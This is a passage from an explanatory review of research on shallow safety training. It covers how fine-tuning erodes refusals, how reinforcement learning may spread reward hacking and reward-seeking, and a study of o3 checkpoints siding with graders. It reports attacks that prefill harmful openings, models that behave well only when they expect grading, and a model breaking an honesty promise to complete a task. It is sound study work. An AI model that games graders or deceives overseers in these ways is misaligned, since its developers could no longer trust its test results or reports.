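These are reductions of 48% to 98%. The paper's introduction gives 96% to 98% across model families, but only Llama 2 reaches that range in these tests. Scores on five tests of general ability changed by no more than 1.2 points. On Llama 2, the researchers also tried recovery examples, which reduced the success rate to 0.8%, almost as low as with their own method. So it is unclear how much the more elaborate objective adds beyond better data.

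### Too little time, or nothing left to learn?

If lack of time limits safety training, a longer run should raise the KL divergence at later positions and help the model recover from harmful openings. If the short run already satisfies the objective, a longer one should have little effect on either.

The invented example shows that the answer may depend on the type of training. Training only on ordinary refusals never provides a direct gradient on what follows a compliant opening, so extra steps can help only indirectly. Reinforcement learning can use the standard goal described earlier, where λ sets how heavily harm counts. Under that goal, the best possible model multiplies the base probability of every harmful reply by e^(−λ), then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. With λ at 5, it would give harmful content after only 11% of compliant openings, compared with 95% for the base model.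 A run that stopped once nearly every opening was a refusal could still be far from that result.

Young's proof that the gradient is zero at later positions does not contradict this, because it applies when the opening already determines whether the reply is harmful. In the example, h would then be exactly 1, and the gradient would be zero. Real openings probably make harm likely but not certain. In that case a slow solution could exist, but training might take a very long time to reach it.

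Lyu and colleagues further trained a safety-trained model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on refusals of 256 harmful requests. After ten passes, it still continued 75% to 84% of replies that had begun harmfully. When they used recovery examples for the same requests and the same number of passes, the rate was 4% to 21%. Changing the data therefore greatly reduced harmful continuations without longer training, while more ordinary refusals left the model's safety training shallow.

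But ten passes through 256 examples in batches of 16 come to only about 160 steps, which is too few to rule out a slow solution. The researchers also counted a reply as harmful if its next 50 tokens contained no common refusal phrase, so the reported rates of harmful replies may be too high. Their theorem explains why a short run stays shallow but not what a long one would do, because it requires the learning rate to shrink as the number of steps grows, which keeps the total change in the weights below a fixed limit.

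Some evidence suggests that too little training can be a problem. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with several existing ones, including direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. With its published settings, direct preference optimisation made Qwen3-8B no safer. With a higher learning rate and eight passes through the training data, the average share of safe replies in conversation tests was 80.2%, compared with 46.1% before this training. But the researchers changed both settings at once and measured overall safety, which could improve without becoming any deeper.

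None of these experiments varied only the length of safety training while measuring its depth. A better test would train on ordinary refusals for far longer than usual and, at several checkpoints, measure KL divergence at later token positions and how often the model recovers from harmful openings. The evidence so far suggests that missing data are the main problem when developers fine-tune on written refusals. With reinforcement learning, the problem could be either missing data or too little training.

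### Ways to deepen safety training

Researchers have tried to deepen safety training in several ways. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) moved part of it into pretraining. Ma and colleagues trained models to make an explicit safety decision before replying. The table shows what each remedy changes.

| Remedy | Data | Objective | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Adds refusals that follow harmful openings | Unchanged | Short extra stage |
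| Targeted completion | Adds harmful replies and mathematics problems | Adds a penalty and a teacher | Short extra stage |
| Explicit safety decision | Adds harmful and harmless conversations and a new reply format | Rewards the right decision or a safe reply | Extra stage of reinforcement learning |
| Safety judgements in pretraining | Adds judgements throughout the text | Unchanged | Extends safety training across pretraining |

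All of these remedies add some training, but each also changes something other than the length of training. Their success rates are also hard to compare because the researchers used different tests and ways of judging replies.

#### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, an ordinary refusal followed the request, and the rest of the time the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also trained the model on harmless requests paired with its original replies to preserve its normal behaviour.

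Before this training, the model continued 42% to 57% of replies that had begun harmfully, and afterwards it continued only 3% to 5%. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, so the training changed the model further into the reply. In a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training gave weaker protection against attacks that work through the wording of the request. One such attack's success rate fell by only about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%.

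In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, recovery examples of this kind also helped less when the harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, and these attacks still succeeded 18% to 34% of the time. The researchers reduced this to 3% to 6% by training on refusals with harmful text in the middle, placed at the point from which the current model was most likely to continue harmfully. That training worked no better than ordinary recovery examples against harmful openings. Each method worked best in the situation its data covered, as we would expect if the models were learning specific kinds of recovery.

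#### An explicit safety decision

Ma and colleagues accept that the start of a reply largely determines the rest, and they try to use this. Their models write a line about the user's intention, then a line deciding whether to comply or refuse, and then the reply. In one version, the reward is 1 if the decision matches the known purpose of the conversation and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise. A simple program can check this, so training does not need a second model as a judge.

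The method is meant for conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges over several messages. Averaged over five safety tests, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Asking the models to use the same format without this training raised the share to 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen, so training accounted for most of Llama's gain but slightly less than half of Qwen's.

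The models also refused more harmless requests. On one test, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. The researchers describe the overall loss of helpfulness as modest, but a developer of a general assistant might not accept an increase this large.

Training changed the models mainly in the lines leading up to the decision, and the effect faded during the reply. Ma and colleagues tested how much the decision mattered by writing it for the model. When they wrote a decision to refuse, even the untrained models always replied safely, much as base models did when Qi and colleagues started their replies with a refusal.

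When given a decision to comply, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones stayed far safer. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision. But when harmful text followed a decision to refuse, the trained Llama model gradually became less safe as the text got longer, while the trained Qwen model ended up little safer than the untrained one.

#### Safety data in pretraining

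Li and colleagues inserted a judgement, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after roughly every 100 words of pretraining text. Each unsafe judgement also named the type of harm and included an end-of-text marker to teach the model to stop. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text, then used the same format in fine-tuning.

They compared this model with one that saw the judgements only in fine-tuning, to test whether seeing them in pretraining mattered. The model that saw them in both stages recognised 91.2% of unsafe replies, compared with 80.4% for the other model, but slightly more of its warnings were false alarms. It was also harder to attack, and this advantage held for models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

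More training may have made the behaviour sturdier, as the time explanation predicts. But the judgements in pretraining also covered a much wider range of text and came earlier, so the comparison can't separate the effects of amount, variety and timing. The version with only fine-tuning also became much better at classifying replies as the models grew, so larger models may need less of this pretraining. The researchers suggest adding judgements only to the later part of pretraining.

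Li and colleagues found that removing harmful text from pretraining, a simpler option, can leave the harmful ability in place. They built an artificial medical dataset in which drugs have good or bad effects, and removed every statement that started from a bad effect and named a drug that causes it. In attack tests, a small model could still name such a drug 31% of the time, because it had learned the drugs' effects and could work backwards from an effect to a drug. Removing all mention of bad effects stopped nearly all successful attacks, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. Keeping the bad effects in the data and adding safety judgements reduced successful attacks to 8%, with 75% accuracy on harmless questions.

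The protection these judgements provide depends on the developer controlling later fine-tuning and how the model runs. It largely failed when the researchers removed those controls and fine-tuned the model on harmful examples.

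## How further training weakens and restores safety behaviour

Safety training can lose much of its effect when someone later trains the model on other data, even harmless data. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small safety-trained models on several datasets and then gave them 520 harmful requests. A judge model scored the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores when fine-tuning could change all the weights.

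| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 random instruction examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 instruction examples selected by gradient matching | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Training on the mathematics problems weakened Qwen's safety behaviour almost as much as training on the harmful examples did, but it hardly affected Llama's. The selected instruction examples weakened Llama's safety behaviour far more than the random ones, although both sets came from the same dataset. Earlier researchers had chosen the selected examples as likely to weaken safety, based on their gradients.

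Unlike longer safety training, training on new data creates a new objective with its own slow solution. Refusing harmful requests may make no difference to that objective, so we cannot use the learning-speed account to predict how safe the model will end up, although some behaviours may still change faster than others.

### Two forces on a safety-tuned model

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives an equation for how supervised fine-tuning changes safety. Its alignment score, S, is the average probability, over a set of prompts, that the model gives an aligned reply, such as a safe one.

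In the simplest case, each reply is a single token and raising the score of one reply does not directly affect the score of another. The researchers call this the identity kernel. One training step then changes the alignment score by

change in S = η × S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

where η is the learning rate. The two forces are

driving force = Σ p(x)[a(x) − b(x)]

rebound force = −S Σ a(x)² + (1 − S) Σ b(x)²

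Here a(x) is the share of reply x among the model's aligned replies, b(x) is its share among the other replies, and p(x) is its share in the new training data. The driving force is positive when the new data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its other replies.

The rebound force depends only on the model's current replies. The sum of a(x)² measures how concentrated the aligned replies are. It is 1 if the model always gives the same refusal, and 0.1 if it uses ten refusals equally often. The force arises because each training step lowers a reply's score in proportion to its current probability, unless the new data raise that score again.

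Suppose 90% of a model's replies are aligned. If the refusals have a concentration of 0.8 and the other replies 0.1, the rebound force is

−0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.71

If the refusals have a concentration of 0.1, it is −0.08. Suppose the new data contain unsafe replies in the same proportions as the model's own unsafe replies. The driving force is −0.1 in both cases, so the totals are −0.81 and −0.18. The model with narrow refusals loses safety 4.5 times as fast because most of its safety depends on one stock reply, and lowering that reply's score removes most of its refusals.

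A model does not drift back on its own, though the word "force" may suggest that it does. If the new data exactly match the model's current replies, the two forces cancel and the alignment score stays the same.

The gating factor S(1 − S), the probability of an aligned reply times the probability of any other, also affects how fast safety changes. It is 0.25 when half the replies are aligned, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. A very safe model therefore changes slowly at first and then faster, even under constant training pressure. This could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly. The log-odds of an aligned reply, log[S/(1 − S)], show the change earlier because they change in proportion to the two forces, without the gating factor.

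For longer replies, the equation adds up the effects at every token position. Earlier positions usually count for more, which is consistent with safety changes being concentrated in the first few tokens. A kernel, K, measures how much an update on one piece of text changes the model's scores on another. K is too large to measure in a language model, so the equation can give the direction of effects and compare them, but it can't produce numerical forecasts.

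### Testing the reversal

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They started from base models to avoid the effects of earlier safety training. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because its base version already behaved safely. After a short warm-up on ordinary instructions, each stage used 8,192 examples. They repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

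In the main safety experiment, the models trained first on safe replies to harmful requests and then on unsafe ones. Their safety quickly returned to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. Conversely, models that had trained on harmful advice soon stopped giving misaligned answers when they trained on good advice. The equation allows for this recovery because the rebound force becomes positive when most of a model's replies are misaligned.

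To test the effect of narrow data, the researchers made four sets of safe replies to the same harmful requests:

- one fixed refusal sentence
- ten refusal sentences
- replies written by Qwen3-8B
- those replies rewritten in ten styles

Models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster from the same starting level, whether the second stage used unsafe replies or ordinary instructions. The result with ordinary instructions is better evidence of a rebound, because they do not directly teach the model to give unsafe replies.

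But the sets differ in more than variety. The refusal templates are probably much shorter than Qwen's replies, so the models may have learned less from them. The narrower sets also produced less safe models in the first stage, which the researchers attribute to a stronger rebound. The single-token equation does not support that explanation, because narrow data also strengthen the driving force, so a model trained on a fixed refusal should become safe faster. The results support using varied safety data, but they do not show that concentration alone explains the difference.

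### Lost behaviour can leave a trace

Huang and colleagues then repeated the first stage's training as a third stage, starting from second-stage checkpoints whose safety had returned to within half a percentage point of its original level. Models that had spent longer in the first stage became safe again faster. They call this the rehearsal priming effect and found it for safety, misalignment and the tone of film reviews. They report the speeds only in graphs.

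After a full reversal, Gemma-2-2B behaved no more safely than it had originally, but it still gave a higher probability to the safe replies from the first stage. The typical probability per token was about 25% for the original model, 32% after a first stage of 128 steps and a full reversal, and 35% after 1,024 steps and a reversal. These figures are geometric means over the three seeds.

Some of the increase may come from the second stage, which used the same kinds of requests. For positive film reviews, the typical probability rose from 5.0% to 5.6% after a first stage of 128 steps, but reached only 5.7% after 1,024. Training on negative reviews in the second stage could have made any review more likely. A model trained only on the second stage would be a useful comparison. It is harder for the second stage to explain why the increase grows with the length of the first stage, a pattern that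 fits the faster re-alignment.

The equation shows how such a trace can exist. The alignment score measures how often the model gives a safe reply, but not how likely each safe reply is. Reversal can restore the original score while leaving those likelihoods changed, and the changed likelihoods strengthen the driving force when the model is trained on the old data again.

In the experiments, a few steps of training on harmful advice brought broad misbehaviour back in models that had recovered from emergent misalignment. Two checkpoints can therefore pass the same test and still react very differently to further training. Developers could check for this by briefly training copies of a repaired model and a never-misaligned model on harmful data, then comparing them.

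The theory assumes that the relative sizes of the effects in K stay roughly constant during fine-tuning. This is plausible for short runs at low learning rates, but a slow solution that reorganises the network would change K, so the theory might fail to predict it. The experiments were also unlikely to reveal such a solution, because they were short and used no weight decay, which drives the late takeover in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

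### Why harmless updates can drift towards safety weights

Safety seems to depend on relatively few directions in the space of a model's weights. Because a model has billions of weights, we might expect an update for an unrelated task to be almost orthogonal to those directions, so that it barely moves the model along them. Some defences remove any remaining overlap. Springer and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because an update that starts orthogonal may not remain orthogonal.

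An invented example with two weights shows how. Weight x helps with the new task, and safety depends on weight y. The fine-tuning loss is

L = −x − xy

and training starts with both weights at 0. The gradient on y is zero at first, so only x moves. But once x has increased, raising y also reduces the loss, and gradient descent starts to change it. Early in training, x is roughly t and y is roughly t²/2, where t is training time. The new task does not involve safety, but progress on it has created a reason to change the safety weight.

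The general version uses the same expansion. If g is the gradient at the start and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the weights move by approximately

−t × g + (t²/2) × Hg

The first term can be orthogonal to the safety directions while the second is not. Any movement along those directions therefore grows with t². For small changes, the loss of safety is

½ × (change in weights)ᵀ F (change in weights)

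where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction affects the model's safe replies. Squaring a movement that grows with t² gives a loss that grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would then make the loss 16 times as large, compared with four times if the first update already pointed along a safety direction.

Springer and colleagues present this t⁴ growth as a lower bound on the loss of safety when safety depends on a few sensitive directions, the first update nearly avoids them, and curvature bends later updates towards them. But the proof subtracts an error term that can grow with t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the bound does not follow without a further argument that this term is negligible. The two-weight example does produce t⁴ growth, which shows that the mechanism is possible, but the proof does not establish that it is inevitable.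 The law also applies only early in training, and the researchers did not test it by measuring safety over time.

Their experiments tested other parts of the theory. They estimated F from 100 safe replies and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. They then calculated an overlap score by putting the actual weight change from fine-tuning into the formula above. When training could change all the weights, this score separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones.

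The score did not clearly identify the 100 selected instruction examples, which are the hardest case to recognise by reading the data, and it did not work well with LoRA. Because it requires the weights after fine-tuning, developers can use it to replace or supplement a safety test, but not to detect a problem before training starts. The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness score fell from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics.

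### Does a model spring back to pretraining?

Another explanation is that safety training is easy to undo because pretraining used so much more data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since giving a text a higher probability makes it possible to store the text in fewer bits. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the theory gives

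size of dataset × change in fit to that dataset ≈ constant

Further training acts on a model like a force pulling on two springs joined end to end, which stretches the weaker spring further. If pretraining used 2 trillion tokens and safety training used 100 million, the model's fit to the safety data would change about 20,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The theorem describes a model that compresses all the datasets together. In practice, developers train on one dataset after another, so the order, the learning rate and the number of steps also matter. The theorem includes none of these, so it can't be used to predict how quickly safety will disappear. It also relies on an assumed distribution of the data, which the researchers list as its main theoretical limitation.

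In the first of two tests of elasticity, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on replies from another. In all 27 comparisons, training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's replies gave a higher loss than the reverse, by 0.0002 to 0.096. They conclude that models resist alignment, but loss also depends on how predictable the text is, and the later checkpoints may simply have written less predictable replies.

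The second test resembles the reversal experiments above. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples scored higher before the second round of training, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones also declined faster at first, as did versions of TinyLlama trained on more pretraining data. In both cases, the decline then slowed.

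These results suggest that large, heavily pretrained models with a lot of safety training may revert fastest. *Continual Safety Alignment* extends this idea to individual examples.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the faster reversal to deeper alignment moving a model further from its pretrained state, which strengthens the pull back towards that state.

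However, the second-stage data directly taught the models the opposite behaviour, so a fall in safety does not by itself show a pull towards pretraining. Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating this pull by using ordinary instructions. The trace of earlier training they found also shows that a model can return to its original behaviour without becoming the original model again. Elasticity may describe the general direction of change, but it does not explain what remains of the earlier training.

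### Learning rate and weight averaging

Some of the damage that harmless data does to safety behaviour comes from how developers run the training. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,000 ordinary instructions. With standard settings, the model gave harmful replies to 16.0% of harmful requests. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and other settings reduced this to 4.6%, while its score on a general test of helpfulness rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

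The effect of longer training depended on the learning rate. At a high rate, the share of harmful replies stayed high regardless of the number of passes through the data. At a lower rate, more passes reduced the share from 15.6% to 8.6% without making the model less useful. Longer training therefore does not always make a model less safe, and a developer who stopped the low-rate run early would have kept a less safe model.

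Kim and colleagues found that models trained at low learning rates stayed safer, even when they were trained for longer to make up for the smaller steps. This is hard to reconcile with a law based only on t, because in the gradient-flow equations that Springer and colleagues use, a low learning rate over many steps has the same effect as a high rate over few. Large, noisy steps may push a model out of the region where it behaves safely, an effect that the smooth equations leave out.

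The researchers also tried averaging the weights during training:

new average = m × old average + (1 − m) × current weights

This reduced harmful replies on Dolly to 2.7%, with a helpfulness score of 4.33. The table shows that other models benefited too.

| Model, trained on Dolly | Standard settings | Tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
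| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |

The Llama figure for averaging differs slightly between the paper's tables. Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit to the average preserving the original model's safety. But their best result used m = 0.25, and with the formula as printed, the original weights would make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. Averaging clearly helped in these tests, but probably for some other reason, such as smoother updates.

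The choice of data still mattered, as training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, produced no harmful replies in the same test. With tuned settings, Llama also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones (74.8%, down from 80.5%). Weight averaging largely avoided this drop.

### The training objective matters more in longer runs

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning objectives at different training lengths. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics and three other tasks, then tested the model with prompts designed to get around its safety training.

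The training objectives produced similar levels of safety after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but safety on the mathematics task differed between them by 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. The attack success rate rose fastest with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Attacks succeeded least often after odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines a supervised loss with a comparison between better and worse replies.

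ORPO was the safest objective but not the best at the task. At 800,000 tokens, attacks on the ORPO model succeeded 8.7% of the time, and the model solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model learns to link that behaviour to the request. With this method, attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time, and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

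A separate test measured how often the model gave manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic answers. Clear changes appeared only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, and supervised fine-tuning caused the largest changes. Inoculation prompting did little to prevent them, while ORPO and a KL penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. A developer who compared training objectives in a short run would have missed these differences.

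The evidence that the objective itself is responsible is weaker than the paper suggests. The two preference methods also trained on unsafe replies as examples to reject, so they received safety information that ordinary fine-tuning did not. When the researchers averaged the attack results over all training lengths, most differences between objectives were within the margin of error. On mathematics, the KL penalty had the highest average attack success rate, 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning, although the paper describes the penalty as protective. These averages could hide a benefit in long runs, but they do not support a general ranking of the objectives.

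### How much of the loss is predictable?

Elasticity predicts that a larger model will revert more, all else being equal, but in the comparison of Qwen and Llama on the mathematics problems, the smaller model lost far more safety. This does not refute the theory, because the two models come from different families and have different training histories, but it shows how little the theory can predict about a particular case.

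The forces in Huang and colleagues' equation could explain the contrast if Qwen's refusals were narrower or more closely linked to the mathematics data, but nobody has measured either. The equation is more useful for comparing versions of one model, where it explains why varied refusals might last longer and why a steady change can look like a sudden collapse.

Curvature could also explain the contrast, but the overlap score can identify a dangerous update only after training has produced it. The t⁴ law could be used for forecasting if someone measured safety at many early checkpoints and found that the loss grew as predicted. The law could hold only briefly, since 16 times as much training would multiply the loss by more than 65,000.

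A simpler explanation is that Springer and colleagues trained Qwen at twice Llama's learning rate. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this could have a large effect, so it may explain some of the apparent difference between the models. Learning rate and batch size are the easiest of these factors for a developer to control, and adjusting them removed most of the harmful replies in several tests. Developers still need to test the final model, because the data also matter and differences between objectives may appear only in longer runs.

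## How longer reinforcement learning changes what a model aims at

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own replies, so a behaviour that earns slightly more reward becomes more common and is then reinforced more often. A behaviour that is rare at the end of a short run can therefore become dominant if training continues. Some researchers expect that models trained for longer will learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, whatever the developer intended.

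### Traits, reward hacking and reward-seeking

A trait is a measurable property of a model's reply, such as whether it contains a lie. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives each possible reply a score of 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level is the average score, weighted by how likely the model is to give each reply.

Meinke (2026) complains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that people often confuse two traits that matter here. One is reward hacking, which means taking actions that the designers did not intend but that earn high reward. His example is a well-known game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to collect points. The agent had no concept of reward, so it was not reasoning about it.

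Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on the answer. For example, a coding model might notice that it could cheat by writing code that passes only the given tests, but decide not to because a grader would probably catch it. That model is seeking reward without hacking it. A competent reward-seeker can behave well while it expects a capable grader and badly when it expects none. Two checkpoints could therefore get the same score on a safety test even if one of them behaves well only because it expects to be graded.

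*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a description of a model's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions. In this sense, a model can "aim at" something without having human-like desires.

### How a rare trait spreads

Many developers use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt. Each reply's reward is compared with the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, and the update makes the better replies more likely. For this method, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics:

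change in log-odds per batch ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of replies with the trait. The trait's advantage, g, is the extra reward it gets over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. The constant κη depends on the training recipe. The factor π(1 − π) appears because the update depends on comparing replies with the trait to replies without it, and such comparisons are few when the trait is rare.

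Suppose κη is 1 and g is 0.1 (both numbers are invented), so the trait raises reward by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows how common the trait becomes from three starting levels.

| Batches of training | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10% | 1.6% | 91% |
| 400 | 0.11% | 4.3% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.11% | 16% | 99% |
| 600 | 0.11% | 89% | 99% |

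The trait takes about 470 batches to go from 1% to 10% of replies, but only about 130 more to reach 90%. A developer who stopped at batch 400 would have a model that shows the trait in 4.3% of its replies, and a test of 20 replies would miss it about 40% of the time. A straight line through the first 400 batches would predict a rate of 6% at batch 600, but the rate by then is 89%.

In supervised fine-tuning, the log-odds of a trait can show a change before the share of replies with the trait does. They are less useful as a warning under GRPO, because they also move slowly while the trait is rare. The equation also leaves out chance. When 0.1% of replies have the trait, a batch of 500 has only about a 39% chance of containing it even once, so whether the trait becomes more common at all could depend on luck.

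The Beam researchers compared this kind of forecast with what happened in training. The model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning helped predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but some traits became much more or less common in between. Forecasts that combined a trait's starting level with its reward advantage were more accurate. The researchers fitted the learning constant to a single run, so it might need refitting for a different training recipe.

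### Separating the pressures on a trait

A trait can spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* used GRPO to train a very simple policy, a table listing the probability of each possible reply to each prompt. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the reply, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. With the same reward function in every case, the trait still became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

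They tracked the trait with the Price equation, another borrowing from evolutionary biology. For replies with fixed trait scores, it can be written as

change in trait level = Cov(w, s)

where s is a reply's trait score and w is its new probability divided by its old one. If 1% of replies have the trait and an update makes each of them 20% more likely, the covariance is 0.012 − 0.010 = 0.002, and the trait level rises to 1.2%.

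In a table like this one, the equation is true by definition, so the close match in the experiment is expected. The equation describes a change once we know how the probabilities moved. To forecast a change, researchers also need to know which replies the next updates will make more likely, and why.

Trait Selection Decomposition is a broader attempt to answer that question. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduced it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It splits the change in how often a trait appears into the training pressures behind it and quantifies them. If a misaligned trait is spreading, a developer who knows which pressure is responsible can remove the cause instead of training against the symptom. The researchers report that the framework held up in tests on several reinforcement learning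 pipelines and models.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because almost every environment has a grader.

The Beam equation shows why this could happen. Suppose a specialised habit works in only one environment and has twice the advantage of a general strategy (g = 0.2 instead of 0.1). Both start at 1% of replies, and we treat each one separately. If all 600 batches come from a single environment, the habit reaches half of replies in about 270 batches and the general strategy takes about 540. If the 600 batches are split equally between ten environments, each specialised habit gets only 60 batches and ends at about 1.3%, while the general strategy benefits from all 600 and ends at 89%.

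The general strategy can beat the specialised habits only if what the model learns about it in one environment carries over to the others. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges, makes the same qualification. If nothing carried over, the general strategy would have to spread separately in each environment, and the specialised habits would win because their advantage is larger.

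In that toy model, as summarised in *Puria's Shortform* (2026), a model can act on several motivations, each leading to its own behaviour. When a behaviour earns high reward, the model gets better at it and becomes more likely to act on the motivation behind it. Both effects spread to similar tasks.

A trait's advantage can therefore grow during training. The comment calls this the "learnability" of a motivation, and suggests that reasoning about reward could start out ineffective but improve quickly. This could make an early trend misleading. Suppose a trait that starts in 1% of replies has a disadvantage of 0.05 for the first 200 batches, while the model is still bad at it, and an advantage of 0.1 from then on. The trait falls to 0.84% of replies by batch 200, so a developer would think training was removing it, but it reaches half of replies after about 640 more batches.

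The reasons to expect reward-seeking also apply to other motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Doing what the developer intends is also a general strategy, so varied training should encourage it too, as long as the graders reward it.

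### When the starting model decides the outcome

Stopping early makes the biggest difference when a trait is rare at the start and has a real advantage. In the table above, a trait that starts at 1% is still uncommon at batch 400. If it starts at 5%, it has already taken over by batch 200, so a developer would have to stop almost immediately or change the starting model. If it starts at 0.1%, all the stopping points in the table are about equally safe.

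In the table-based experiment, a trait that never appears can't spread, even if it would earn more reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues similarly that reward can only act on the motivations a model tries out. But real networks share weights between replies, so an update to one reply changes others, as emergent misalignment shows. Not seeing a trait in the starting model is therefore less reassuring than the table-based experiment suggests.

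The starting model also matters when two motivations earn the same reward. A model that does what the developer intends and one that correctly predicts the grader's judgments can give identical replies. When they do, g is zero, and the equation predicts that each motivation stays as common as it was in the starting model, so neither stopping early nor training longer would help.

Developers might instead change which motivation training reinforces when it rewards a behaviour. Inoculation prompting is meant to reinforce instruction-following rather than reward-seeking. Puria doubts that anyone can yet predict whether it will work. The technique could still strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to some other feature of the training environments.

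Removing general information about graders from the training data could also backfire. Puria describes a scenario in which a model follows automated graders literally but pays more attention to what people mean. If the model knew less about graders, it might not learn to distinguish the two situations and could start taking people's requests literally too. Puria does not think this is the most likely outcome, and nobody has tested it.

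### Versions of o3 from a single run

The best evidence about longer reinforcement learning in a large model comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They studied checkpoints from one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the versions OpenAI released.

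The researchers count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure this by changing the belief and checking whether the behaviour changes. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because models sometimes recognise the test. One model decided to side with users because it thought that was what the graders would reward.

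They therefore fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company memos, to change its beliefs. They made two copies of each checkpoint. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer for-loops, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. The documents described only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave.

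The opposing preferences are essential. In early experiments with only one party's preference, models assumed that the other parties would agree with it. A model that started writing list comprehensions might then have been trying to please users. With the preferences in conflict, it has to side with one of them. The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

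The logit of a rate is its log-odds, and a positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

#### What changed during the run

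Across 14 coding tests and three neutral features of coding style, the o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and EU law, the gap changed little.

In an honesty test, the model promised a supervisor it would be honest, but could then complete its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer completing the task.

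| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
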